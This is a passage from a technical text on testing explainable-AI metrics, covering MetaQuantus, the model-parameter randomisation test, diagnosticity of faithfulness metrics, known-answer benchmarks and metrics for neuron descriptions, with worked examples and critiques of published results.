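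## Testing how a metric responds to noise and to damage

A correlation between two metrics does not show why they agree, but an experiment can narrow down the reasons. One can alter the image or the network, then check that the metric's scores change little after a trivial alteration and substantially after a severe one. Hedström and colleagues built the MetaQuantus framework around these two checks, which they regard as tests of reliability.

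### How MetaQuantus scores a metric

The procedure needs a metric, a network, N test images and L explanation methods.

1. Score each method's explanation of each image.
2. Apply a minor perturbation, meaning one that leaves the predicted class unchanged. Hedström and colleagues either add a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to every pixel, or multiply every weight in the network by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001.
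3. Compute new explanations and score them. Repeat K times with fresh noise.
4. Do the same with a disruptive perturbation, meaning one that changes the predicted class, but keep explaining the class that the network originally predicted. The pixel noise now ranges from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation for the weights is 2.
5. Compare the scores from before and after.

The comparison produces four numbers between 0 and 1. Two of them come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs each image's score before the perturbation with its score afterwards. The test returns a p-value, the probability of an imbalance between rises and falls at least as large as the one observed, if both were equally likely. Let pₖ be the p-value for the k-th perturbation. Then:

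score stability = (1/K) Σ pₖ, after minor perturbations;

score reaction = 1 − (1/K) Σ pₖ, after disruptive perturbations.

The other two numbers are proportions of the N × L combinations of image and method, with the scores averaged over the K perturbations:

ranking stability = the share of ranks that minor perturbations leave unchanged;

worsening = the share of scores that are worse after disruptive perturbations.

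For example, if noise makes the top two of three methods swap places on an image, one of the three ranks is unchanged. The final score, called meta-consistency, is the average of the four numbers.

Hedström and colleagues applied the procedure to ten metrics. The table gives the results for two of them on 206 ImageNet photographs, with three explanation methods.

| Metric and what was perturbed | Score stability | Score reaction | Ranking stability | Worsening | Average |
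|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping, network | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Pixel-Flipping, image | 0.518 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.574 | 0.623 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, network | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, image | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.470 |

The average of the four scores in the first row is (0.515 + 1.000 + 0.719 + 0.863) / 4 = 0.774. Averaging the two rows for each metric gives an overall score of 0.698 for Pixel-Flipping and 0.480 for Faithfulness Correlation.

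Ranking stability accounts for over two fifths of the gap between the metrics, while score stability accounts for almost none of it. With three methods, a random ranking would match the original in a third of the places on average, and Faithfulness Correlation did no better. Its instability probably comes from the new pixel sets and replacement values it draws on every run, rather than from the tiny perturbations. Scoring the same explanations twice without perturbation would show how much of the instability comes from the metric itself.

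### What the average can reach

Hedström and colleagues treat 1 as the score of an ideal metric and observe that no metric reached it. A calculation that their paper does not include shows that a sound metric normally could not. Score stability is an average of p-values. When a perturbation has no systematic effect, the signed-rank test returns all values between 0 and 1 about equally often, which is why a 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The average is then 0.5, and adding perturbations only brings it closer to 0.5. A metric that was perfect in the other three respects would therefore score about

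(0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875.

The published results fit this calculation. The 20 score stability values on ImageNet, two for each metric, average 0.500, and 16 of them lie between 0.39 and 0.59.

Ties can raise the value above 0.5, and if no score changes, the p-value is 1. The Pointing Game returns only 0 or 1 for each explanation, so most of its scores stay the same, and its score stability was 0.685 and 0.868. Hedström and colleagues also tested a dummy metric that always returns the same scores. It scored 1 for both kinds of stability and 0 for score reaction and worsening, so its average was 0.5, which is higher than Faithfulness Correlation's 0.480. Such a metric can be identified from the four separate scores but not from their average. Hedström and colleagues found exactly the same four scores for the Pointing Game when they perturbed the networks for two sets of small images, one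 of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing.

The value can also fall far below 0.5 for a metric that works well. Complexity, which measures how spread out an attribution is, had score stabilities of only 0.170 and 0.221 on ImageNet, although its rankings never changed. The signed-rank test responds to how consistently the scores move in one direction, and hardly at all to how far they move. If noise raises all 50 scores by a millionth, the p-value is practically zero, but if it raises 25 and lowers the other 25 by equally large amounts, the p-value is close to 1. Complexity's scores may well have shifted uniformly by a tiny amount that could not affect any decision.

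P-values also depend on the number of images. If 60% of the scores fall and 40% rise by the same amount, the p-value is about 0.2 with 50 images and far below 0.001 with 1,000. This may be one reason Faithfulness Correlation had a score reaction of about 0.57 on ImageNet, where Hedström and colleagues used batches of 50 images, and 0.90 on handwritten digits, where they used 1,024.

A metric that returned unrelated random numbers from the same distribution on every run would average 0.5 on score stability, score reaction and worsening, and one third on ranking stability with three methods, for an overall average of 0.458. The realistic range on ImageNet is therefore about 0.46 to 0.875. Pixel-Flipping scores a little above the middle of this range, and Faithfulness Correlation is hardly distinguishable from random numbers. A stored example in *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, a guide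 to the MetaQuantus software and its companion toolkit Quantus, is consistent with this. With ten draws per image, Faithfulness Correlation ranked random attributions third of six methods, above Saliency, which uses the size of the gradient without its sign.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by reporting the four numbers separately and replacing the p-values with the size of the change relative to the usual gap between explanation methods' scores. A change much smaller than that gap will rarely affect which method ranks first.

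### Whether damage must lower the score

MetaQuantus gives a metric more credit the more often its scores worsen after a disruption. But step 4 also computes new explanations for the damaged network, and a good explanation method may explain a damaged network as accurately as an intact one. For example, the model 3*a* + *b* has gradient (3, 1). If random damage changes the model to −6*a* + 0.5*b*, the gradient becomes (−6, 0.5). Each gradient exactly predicts how any change in the features affects its model's output, so infidelity is zero before and after the damage. These scores are correct, but MetaQuantus would give infidelity no credit for worsening or for score reaction.

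Hedström and colleagues justify the criterion by assuming that explanations of the intact network are already about as good as the method can produce, so any real change must make them worse. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice, and they do not expect values near 1.

The criterion looks wrong for one metric they tested, Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly (lower is better). When they damaged the ImageNet network, the metric's score reaction was 1.000 but its worsening was only 0.023, because almost all the explanations had become more stable. A ruined network may really have more stable explanations, in which case the criterion penalized Max-Sensitivity for measuring them correctly.

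A metric can react strongly in the expected direction for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The area under the Pixel-Flipping curve depends on the network's score for the original class at the start of the curve. Damaging the network changes that starting score and therefore the area, whether or not the explanation has become less faithful. The perfect reaction of Pixel-Flipping's scores is therefore weak evidence that the metric responds to faithfulness.

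The criterion is more useful when there is a separate reason to expect scores to fall. Heavy pixel noise usually scatters an attribution, so fewer explanations should have their highest value inside the box around the object. Only 11% of the Pointing Game's scores worsened on plain handwritten digits, where the box covers about 35% of the image or more. On digits pasted over photographs, 53% worsened when the box covered 25% of the image. Hedström and colleagues conclude that almost any explanation scores well if the box is large enough, which is a defect in the metric.

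A stricter test of a faithfulness metric keeps the old explanation and changes only the network. The attribution (3, 1) is wrong for the changed network, −6*a* + 0.5*b*, so any valid faithfulness metric must score it worse than before. If the changes to *a* and *b* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, infidelity rises from 0 to 9² + 0.5² = 81.25. This test needs no assumption about how well explanation methods work on damaged networks.

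The auditor must also choose how much damage to do, so meta-consistency scores are comparable only between runs that used the same settings. The tutorial, for example, sets the standard deviation for disrupting weights at 0.5 instead of 2.

### The model-parameter randomisation test

Researchers used damage to test explanation methods before anyone used it to test metrics. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) that networks with random weights produced explanations much like those of trained networks. They suspected that the explanations mostly reflected simple features in the lower layers, which depend heavily on the network's architecture.

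A longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), turned the finding into a test. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so an explanation method that is useful for debugging should be sensitive to them. For example, the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. An edge detector draws the same outline for every network, so it fails this requirement.

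The tester replaces the weights with random ones, in a single layer or in a cascade from the output layer to the input. At each stage the tester computes a new explanation and compares it with the original. The comparison can use Spearman's rank correlation or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch. Low similarity counts as a pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of Gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

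The test turns a criterion, dependence on the model's parameters, into a score, so it is a metric and needs validating like any other. Its critics mostly accepted the criterion but disputed whether the score measured it.

### Why a sound method could fail

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the early paper in *A Note about*, examining that paper's result for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, in this case a black image. A black pixel therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero from every network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black.

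These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation once the tester has also replaced the attributions with their absolute values, because the zeros then occupy the bottom ranks in both heatmaps. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both and the other values are positive and unrelated, the correlation for a large image is

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

This gives 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. Two heatmaps can therefore score as almost identical on the test even if they have nothing in common except which pixels are black.

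When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0.0 as they randomised the network. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input, since multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424. They claimed only that this evidence did not count against Integrated Gradients, not that it showed the method to be trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues wrote that their longer paper addresses these concerns.

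How the weights are randomised also affects the result. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) drew random weights from a standard initialisation scheme. The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients was close to zero as soon as they randomised the last layer. In their image tests, all the methods that do not modify gradients were sensitive to the parameters.

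The task can be a confounder too. If each image contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and accurate explanations of the two will look alike. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and compared both with a random network. The explanations highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of the random network. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version of the test, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

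Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, gave a more general reason why a faithful method might not pass. When only the top layers are random, the network has the form

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, then no g can respond to it, so a faithful explanation gives that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation. In one photograph, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant throughout. Only a less faithful explanation could have changed more.

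Randomising the weights in one layer hardly changes some networks. A residual network, or ResNet, has connections that carry signals past each block of layers, so the signals survive when the weights inside a block become random. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet and found that its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

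### Why a useless method could pass

Binder and colleagues also proved that noise does well on the test. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ²_A + σ²_B + C₂),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ²_A and σ²_B are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh static each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unearned advantage.

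This may explain a conflict that Binder and colleagues noticed between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score back through its layers, did badly in the test that randomises the network. But they clearly beat Gradient and Integrated Gradients in the test that replaces patches of the image with blurred copies and measures the effect on the network. The conflict alone does not show which test is at fault, because replacing patches can also produce unfamiliar inputs. The proof about noise and the argument about lower layers are stronger evidence because neither depends on the patch test.

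Binder and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the randomisation test is inadequate for *ranking* explanation methods. In the version published in 2023, they gave a milder warning that people can overinterpret the test if they make it a primary criterion.

MetaQuantus does not detect the weakness, because a metric can respond steadily to small perturbations and sharply to large ones and still give random noise a good score. On ImageNet, MetaQuantus gives the randomisation test an overall score of 0.697, practically the same as Pixel-Flipping's.

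### Repairs and current use

One simple repair is to keep the signs of the attributions and divide each heatmap by its root mean square, instead of stretching it between its minimum and maximum. Another is to randomise from the input layer upward, or compare only the intact network with a fully random one, so that no trained lower layers remain.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two further changes. One, Smooth MPRT, named after the original test's initials, averages the explanations of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing networks. Gradient-based methods did worse once the averaging removed some of their noise, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between explanation methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

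Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of heatmaps. It calculates the entropy ξ of a histogram of the attribution values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins, and reports the relative increase after full randomisation:

(ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network).

A rise in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. Static no longer does well, since its entropy is about the same for both networks. But the histogram ignores where the values are. If we shuffled the pixels in Gradient's heatmaps, every histogram would stay the same, and the meaningless heatmaps would score as well as the originals. The test also assumes that a faithful explanation of a random network has higher entropy, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

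Software can also reintroduce an old mistake. In the tutorial's example, one of the six methods is Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network. Its entropy falls slightly after randomisation, which should rank it last, below random attributions. But the ranking code takes absolute values first, so it treats the fall as a rise and ranks Grad-CAM fourth.

Quantus now offers the original test and both revisions, but researchers still use the original cascade. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes it as a way to assess faithfulness and applies it to a ResNet, the architecture whose outputs can partly survive randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test with absolute rank correlations and takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result is evidence that the method does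 not draw the same picture for every network, as an edge detector would. It cannot show that the highlighted regions are the right ones, because random noise would also have produced a low correlation.

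## Testing metrics where the right explanation is known

Random noise can pass the model-parameter randomisation test because that test compares explanations only with one another, not with a correct explanation. In a known-answer test, the tester instead builds a case in which one explanation is better than another by construction, scores both with the metric, and checks that the better explanation gets the better score. For example, Zhou and Shah used sentences with random labels, where a classifier could be accurate only by relying on the planted words. A metric should therefore give a better score to an explanation that marks those words than to one that marks the rest.

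### Diagnosticity

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) measured how often a metric gets such comparisons right. Write u ≻ v if explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, and u ≻_F v if metric F scores u as more faithful. The diagnosticity of F is

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v),

the probability that F puts the two explanations in the right order. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and a metric that picks at random has 0.5 if it never gives ties.

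Chan and colleagues admit that this is paradoxical, because collecting the pairs requires knowing which explanations are more faithful before there is an agreed way to measure faithfulness. They settled for pairs in which u is very probably more faithful. They generated v by giving each word in a text a random importance between 0 and 1, and u by using LIME, occlusion, or a version of Gradient or Integrated Gradients, chosen at random for each pair. The random attributions don't depend on the model, so the probability ε that v is at least as faithful as u should be small. They proved that using such pairs changes the measured diagnosticity by at most ε.

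They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, one based on the language model BERT and the other on a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The table gives average diagnosticities.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | fall in probability when the top words are removed | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | fall in probability when only the top words are kept | 73.6% | 75.1% |
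| Monotonicity | correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Single-word correlation | correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Words needed to flip | share of words to remove before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Top-word flip | whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. Each needs at most five runs of the classifier per text, compared with an average of 87 for the two correlation metrics.

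The top-word flip scores far below a coin toss, mostly because of ties. Removing one word rarely changes a decision, so the metric gives both explanations the same score on most texts, and diagnosticity counts every tie as a failure. A metric that ties on 85% of pairs, ranks 12% correctly and ranks 3% wrongly has a diagnosticity of 12%, even though it is right on four out of five of the pairs it separates. Testers should report ties separately, because rarely separating explanations is a different fault from ranking them wrongly.

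The higher figures are also less precise than they look, because nobody measured ε. If a tenth of the real attributions were no more faithful than random ones, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on BERT could be anywhere from 74% to 85%. That 11-point range is wider than the 3.4-point spread among the top three metrics.

Some of the successes are automatic. Occlusion always gets a perfect single-word correlation, much as it got the best possible score on Zhou and Shah's deletion rank correlation, so this metric cannot fail on the one-sixth of pairs that use occlusion. All six metrics remove words, which may give them a similar but smaller advantage on pairs that use LIME.

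Distinguishing an attribution from noise is also an easy test. A team choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients needs a metric that can separate two reasonable attributions, and a metric that ranks an attribution above noise three times out of four may do much worse at that. Testing metrics on harder pairs requires a better source of known answers, and Chan and colleagues suggest using models simple enough to read, such as linear regression.

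### Where the answers come from

Researchers have obtained known answers in several ways, and each leaves something open.

| Source | What the tester knows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | the rule that produced the labels | whether the model learned that rule |
| Planted shortcut | a feature that gives the label away | whether the model uses all of it, and nothing else |
| Transparent model | every step of the calculation | how much importance each step deserves |
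| Handcrafted network | every weight | whether trained networks behave similarly |
| Network trained to contain a circuit | which internal parts do the work | whether other networks are organised as cleanly |
| Intervention on a trained model | the effect of removing a part | whether this kind of removal is the relevant one |

Editing a fact stored in a language model is a further source, which suits explanations written in words.

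*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) used synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 48 features, in which different rules label different groups of rows. Moustafa recorded which features determined each label, then scored LIME and another method by how many of those features they found, how many wrong ones they added and how well they ranked the features.

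To validate the score, Moustafa damaged the recorded answers in steps from 0% to 100% by deleting correct features, adding wrong ones or scrambling their order. The score fell as the damage increased. Such graded errors test a metric more finely than a comparison with noise. But this score was almost certain to fall, because it measures overlap with the recorded answer. The procedure would be more informative for a metric like comprehensiveness, which is calculated without that answer.

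The recorded features determined the label, but a trained model may use others. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets and selected 11 that ranged from the easiest to the hardest for a standard model. The model learned the rules least well on the hardest datasets, so the recorded features are a poor guide to the ones it used there. The overall score nevertheless gives the most weight to the most complex datasets.

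*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) accepts a similar gap for images. It pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats all the pixels of the shape as the right explanation. A model is less likely to rely on the background in these images than in real photographs, but it might still tell a square from a circle by a single corner. An explanation that marks only that corner would then be more accurate than one that marks the whole shape.

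Random labels, as in Zhou and Shah's test, make it much safer to infer from the data what a model relies on. Another solution is to write the model by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *XAI-Units* because many different models can fit the same data equally well, so the data alone cannot determine what a trained model relies on. They pair each synthetic dataset with a small network whose weights they set to produce one kind of behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, some features add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the decision. Lee and colleagues compare these cases to unit tests, which programmers use to check single parts of a program. While using these tests, they found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements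 an explanation method.

Even if we know exactly how a network works, we may not know the correct attribution. Lee and colleagues can write a network to compute any given logical formula, but they list no ground-truth attribution for the general case. They default to infidelity there, one of the metrics that need testing.

### When the mechanism is known but the explanation is not

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four metrics on decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, and each result determines the next comparison. The trees predicted a number calculated from the shapes in an image, and each feature was a pixel. They used the pixels on the path the tree followed as the explanation, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples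 were at each step. They treated these explanations as perfectly faithful, so any imperfect score counted against the metric.

| Metric | Expected score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 8.6 × 10⁷ |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. Most of these numbers cannot support that conclusion, because even a perfect explanation might not get the expected score. Region Perturbation replaces patches of the image and averages the resulting drops in the model's output. If a tree predicts 0.4 for an image and never predicts less than 0, its output can drop by at most 0.4, so no explanation of that prediction can score above 0.4.

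The infidelity scores reflect a mismatch of units. The labels in this experiment lie between −1 and 1, and a tree predicts averages of labels, so its output can never change by more than 2. An average infidelity of 86 million must therefore come from the changes that the attribution predicts. Impurity weights are not in the units of the output, so there is no reason to expect them to predict changes in the output.

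The weights are also open to dispute, although the path is not. Suppose that a tree checks pixel *a* first and then pixel *b*, and makes these predictions:

both bright: 0.9
only *a* bright: 0.8
only *b* bright: 0.9
both dark: 0

If *b* is rarely bright in the training images, *a* separates most of them, so the tree splits on *a* first and *a* gets nearly all the impurity weight. But in an image where both are bright, darkening *a* changes nothing, while darkening *b* lowers the prediction to 0.8. If an explanation should identify the pixels the prediction depends on, a bad score for the impurity weights is correct for this image.

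The contrast between the two backgrounds is better evidence, because the study built the explanations the same way for both. Faithfulness Correlation fell by more than half on the textured background, where black is an unusual replacement colour, but Region Perturbation did not fall. The study attributes the decline to unfamiliar inputs. That is plausible, but the study trained a separate tree for each background, so differences between the trees may also have affected the scores.

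A more recent framework avoids the dispute about weights by measuring importance on the trained model itself. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend a benchmark of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They define the true importance of part j as

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j).

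The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing does not give the model an unfamiliar input. The definition also works for a model that has learned its task badly. One classifier, which reads a bird's outline as a sequence of distances from its centre, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of only 0.63. The features that define the bird's species would be a poor guide to what that classifier uses, but one can still measure how removing a wing changes its output.

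This definition is also the definition of occlusion, so the framework is not a fair test of occlusion or any closely related method. This matters for its results on tabular data, where "removing" a feature means lowering it by one of 100 equal steps. Gradient calculates almost exactly the effect of a very small change in a feature. Its overlap with the ground truth was 0.980, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.642 for Integrated Gradients and 0.560 for LIME.

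A different kind of removal could reverse the answer. The labels in this experiment depend on whether the following sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2).

Even when we know the formula completely, we may not know which feature matters more. Suppose x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.0013, while lowering x₂ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.0037, so by this measure x₂ is almost three times as important. Setting x₁ to zero reduces the sum by 0.494, while setting x₂ to zero reduces it by 0.077, so by this measure x₁ is more than six times as important.

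The framework also needs a rule for comparing an attribution with the ground truth, and the choice of rule changed the ranking of methods for silhouettes of the birds. Scored by overlap, Integrated Gradients tied for first with 0.380 and LIME came last with 0.293. Scored by how well an attribution separates relevant pixels from randomly drawn ones, LIME came first with 0.932, and Integrated Gradients got 0.510, close to the chance level of 0.5.

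Known-answer tests are still useful, but they can only test a metric against a particular claim. If users want to know what a slight change in a feature would do, the one-step ground truth is correct and Gradient deserves its high score. In the three-feature model where sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagreed, a tester who called {c} the known answer would fail the sufficiency metric even though it measures what it is supposed to. Shanklin and colleagues describe such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors, and a known-answer test does not remove it. The tester has to choose the claim first and then build a case in which the right answer under that claim is clear.

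### The neuron that responds to pets

The claim is easier to state when the explanation describes one part of a network instead of one output. Researchers often explain a neuron, a single unit in the network, with a short text such as "pets". If the text is meant to describe which inputs activate the neuron, it implies that the neuron should be active whenever an input contains the concept and inactive otherwise.

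Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that most existing metrics for such descriptions compare two lists. One contains the neuron's activation on each input, and the other records whether the concept is present in each input. The concept labels may come from an annotated dataset, from people or from another model. Write A for the set of inputs that activate the neuron and C for the set that contain the concept. Three common metrics are then

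recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|;

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|;

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Suppose there are six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

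Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every photograph that activates the neuron shows an animal. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that "animal" is too broad, but recall doesn't count inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Precision gives "dog" a perfect score because the neuron is active on every dog, and the cat isn't counted. Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score without a tie.

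This weakness affects the very common practice of showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. The practice is popular partly because nobody has to label the many inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that start from the labels of a correct description and do not require a list of broader and narrower concepts.

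1. In the missing-labels test, remove each positive label with a probability of one half. The result imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog".
2. In the extra-labels test, add positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many. The result imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal".

The score should fall after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues put each metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001. They used eight sets of neurons and similar units from image and language models, and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its average share was above 90% on both tests, for both real and simulated neurons.

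Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall. The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
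| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall scores 0% because adding inputs to C can never make A ∩ C smaller. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, fails because it barely changes when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in a share γ of the inputs and the neuron matches it perfectly, doubling the labels creates errors on a further share γ, so accuracy falls from 1 to 1 − γ. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so accuracy would fall by only 0.001 even though half of the labels were wrong. IoU would fall to γ / 2γ = 0.5 and F1 to 2/3, however rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from metrics that handle rare concepts badly.

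The last row of the table shows that sampling can spoil a good metric. Labelling every input is expensive, so some researchers calculate the correlation on a sample, with half the inputs drawn from those that activate the neuron most and half chosen at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated this with 25 inputs of each kind, the correlation fell in the extra-labels test for 60.3% of neurons, down from 99.9%.

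When a simulated neuron matches its concept, all the wrong labels are on inputs that do not activate the neuron, so only the random half of the sample can contain one. A sample without any wrong labels contains no evidence that the description is too broad. If a share γ of all inputs has a wrong label, the probability that 25 random inputs include at least one is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵. This is 93% for γ = 0.1, 22% for γ = 0.01 and 2.5% for γ = 0.001. In the simulations, the correlation fell in 93%, 23% and 2.7% of cases. Oikarinen and colleagues note that evaluators can still oversample active inputs if they correct for it in the calculation.

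Random labels may not represent real concepts well, since someone who calls a dog neuron an "animal" neuron adds cats and bears, not random images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 ImageNet neurons, using the next broader category from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same metrics passed, and recall again scored 0%, but some failing metrics did better. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, rose from 0% to 65%, probably because many real categories are much more than twice as large as the concept they contain.

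Some metrics that passed on average did poorly on particular sets of neurons. On the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, IoU and F1 fell in only 57% of cases when labels were missing, while correlation fell in 99%. The test also favored IoU on hidden neurons, those in the layers before the output. Nobody knows what a hidden neuron responds to, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the concept with the highest IoU as its correct description. Correlation didn't have that advantage, but it passed on every set of neurons.

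### Neurons of known function

The second evaluation in the same paper uses units whose function is known from their training, mostly output neurons. An image classifier has one output neuron for each class, so the right description of the "flamingo" neuron is "flamingo". Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1, and a metric that assigns scores at random gets nearly 0 because very few pairings are correct.

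Correlation had the highest average score across ten sets of models, data and labels, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867. IoU and F1, which always rank descriptions in the same order, scored 0.814. Recall scored 0.672, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.661.

These averages depend on which wrong descriptions are among the candidates. Precision failed the missing-labels test but averaged 0.804 here, close to IoU. That would be expected if most of the wrong candidates were unrelated classes, because precision can rule out "teapot" for a flamingo neuron and is unreliable only for descriptions that are too narrow. Recall's weakness shows up only when the candidates include broad descriptions. In two of the ten sets, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 neurons for broader categories to the 1,000 for single classes, which made those categories candidates too. In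 the one that used the dataset's own labels, recall scored 0.083 and correlation scored 0.940. A tester who left out the broad categories could easily have concluded that recall was good enough.

Passing both label tests is not sufficient for a metric to be reliable, as cosine similarity demonstrates. It divides the sum of the products of two lists by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, c) = Σaᵢcᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σcᵢ²).

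The pet neuron has activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which give a cosine similarity of 1 with "pet" and 0.71 with "animal". Adding 1 to every activation gives (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) and changes the similarities to 0.89 and 0.95. "Animal" now has the higher similarity, although the neuron distinguishes pets from other animals as well as before. The next layer of the network could cancel the added constant, so it need not affect what the network does. When Oikarinen and colleagues made this change to a model trained to recognise features of birds, the score for cosine similarity fell from 0.899 to 0.044. The score for correlation did not change, because correlation subtracts the average first.

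Correlation has passed the tests people have devised so far, but it might fail new ones. It is also a good metric only for testing whether a description correctly identifies the inputs that activate a neuron. A description can instead cover the neuron's effect on the network's output, as the faithfulness metrics that Li and colleagues studied assume. A neuron might respond to pets but have almost no influence on the network's decisions. Oikarinen and colleagues leave descriptions of a neuron's effects outside their framework but consider them equally important.

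### From built cases to ordinary models

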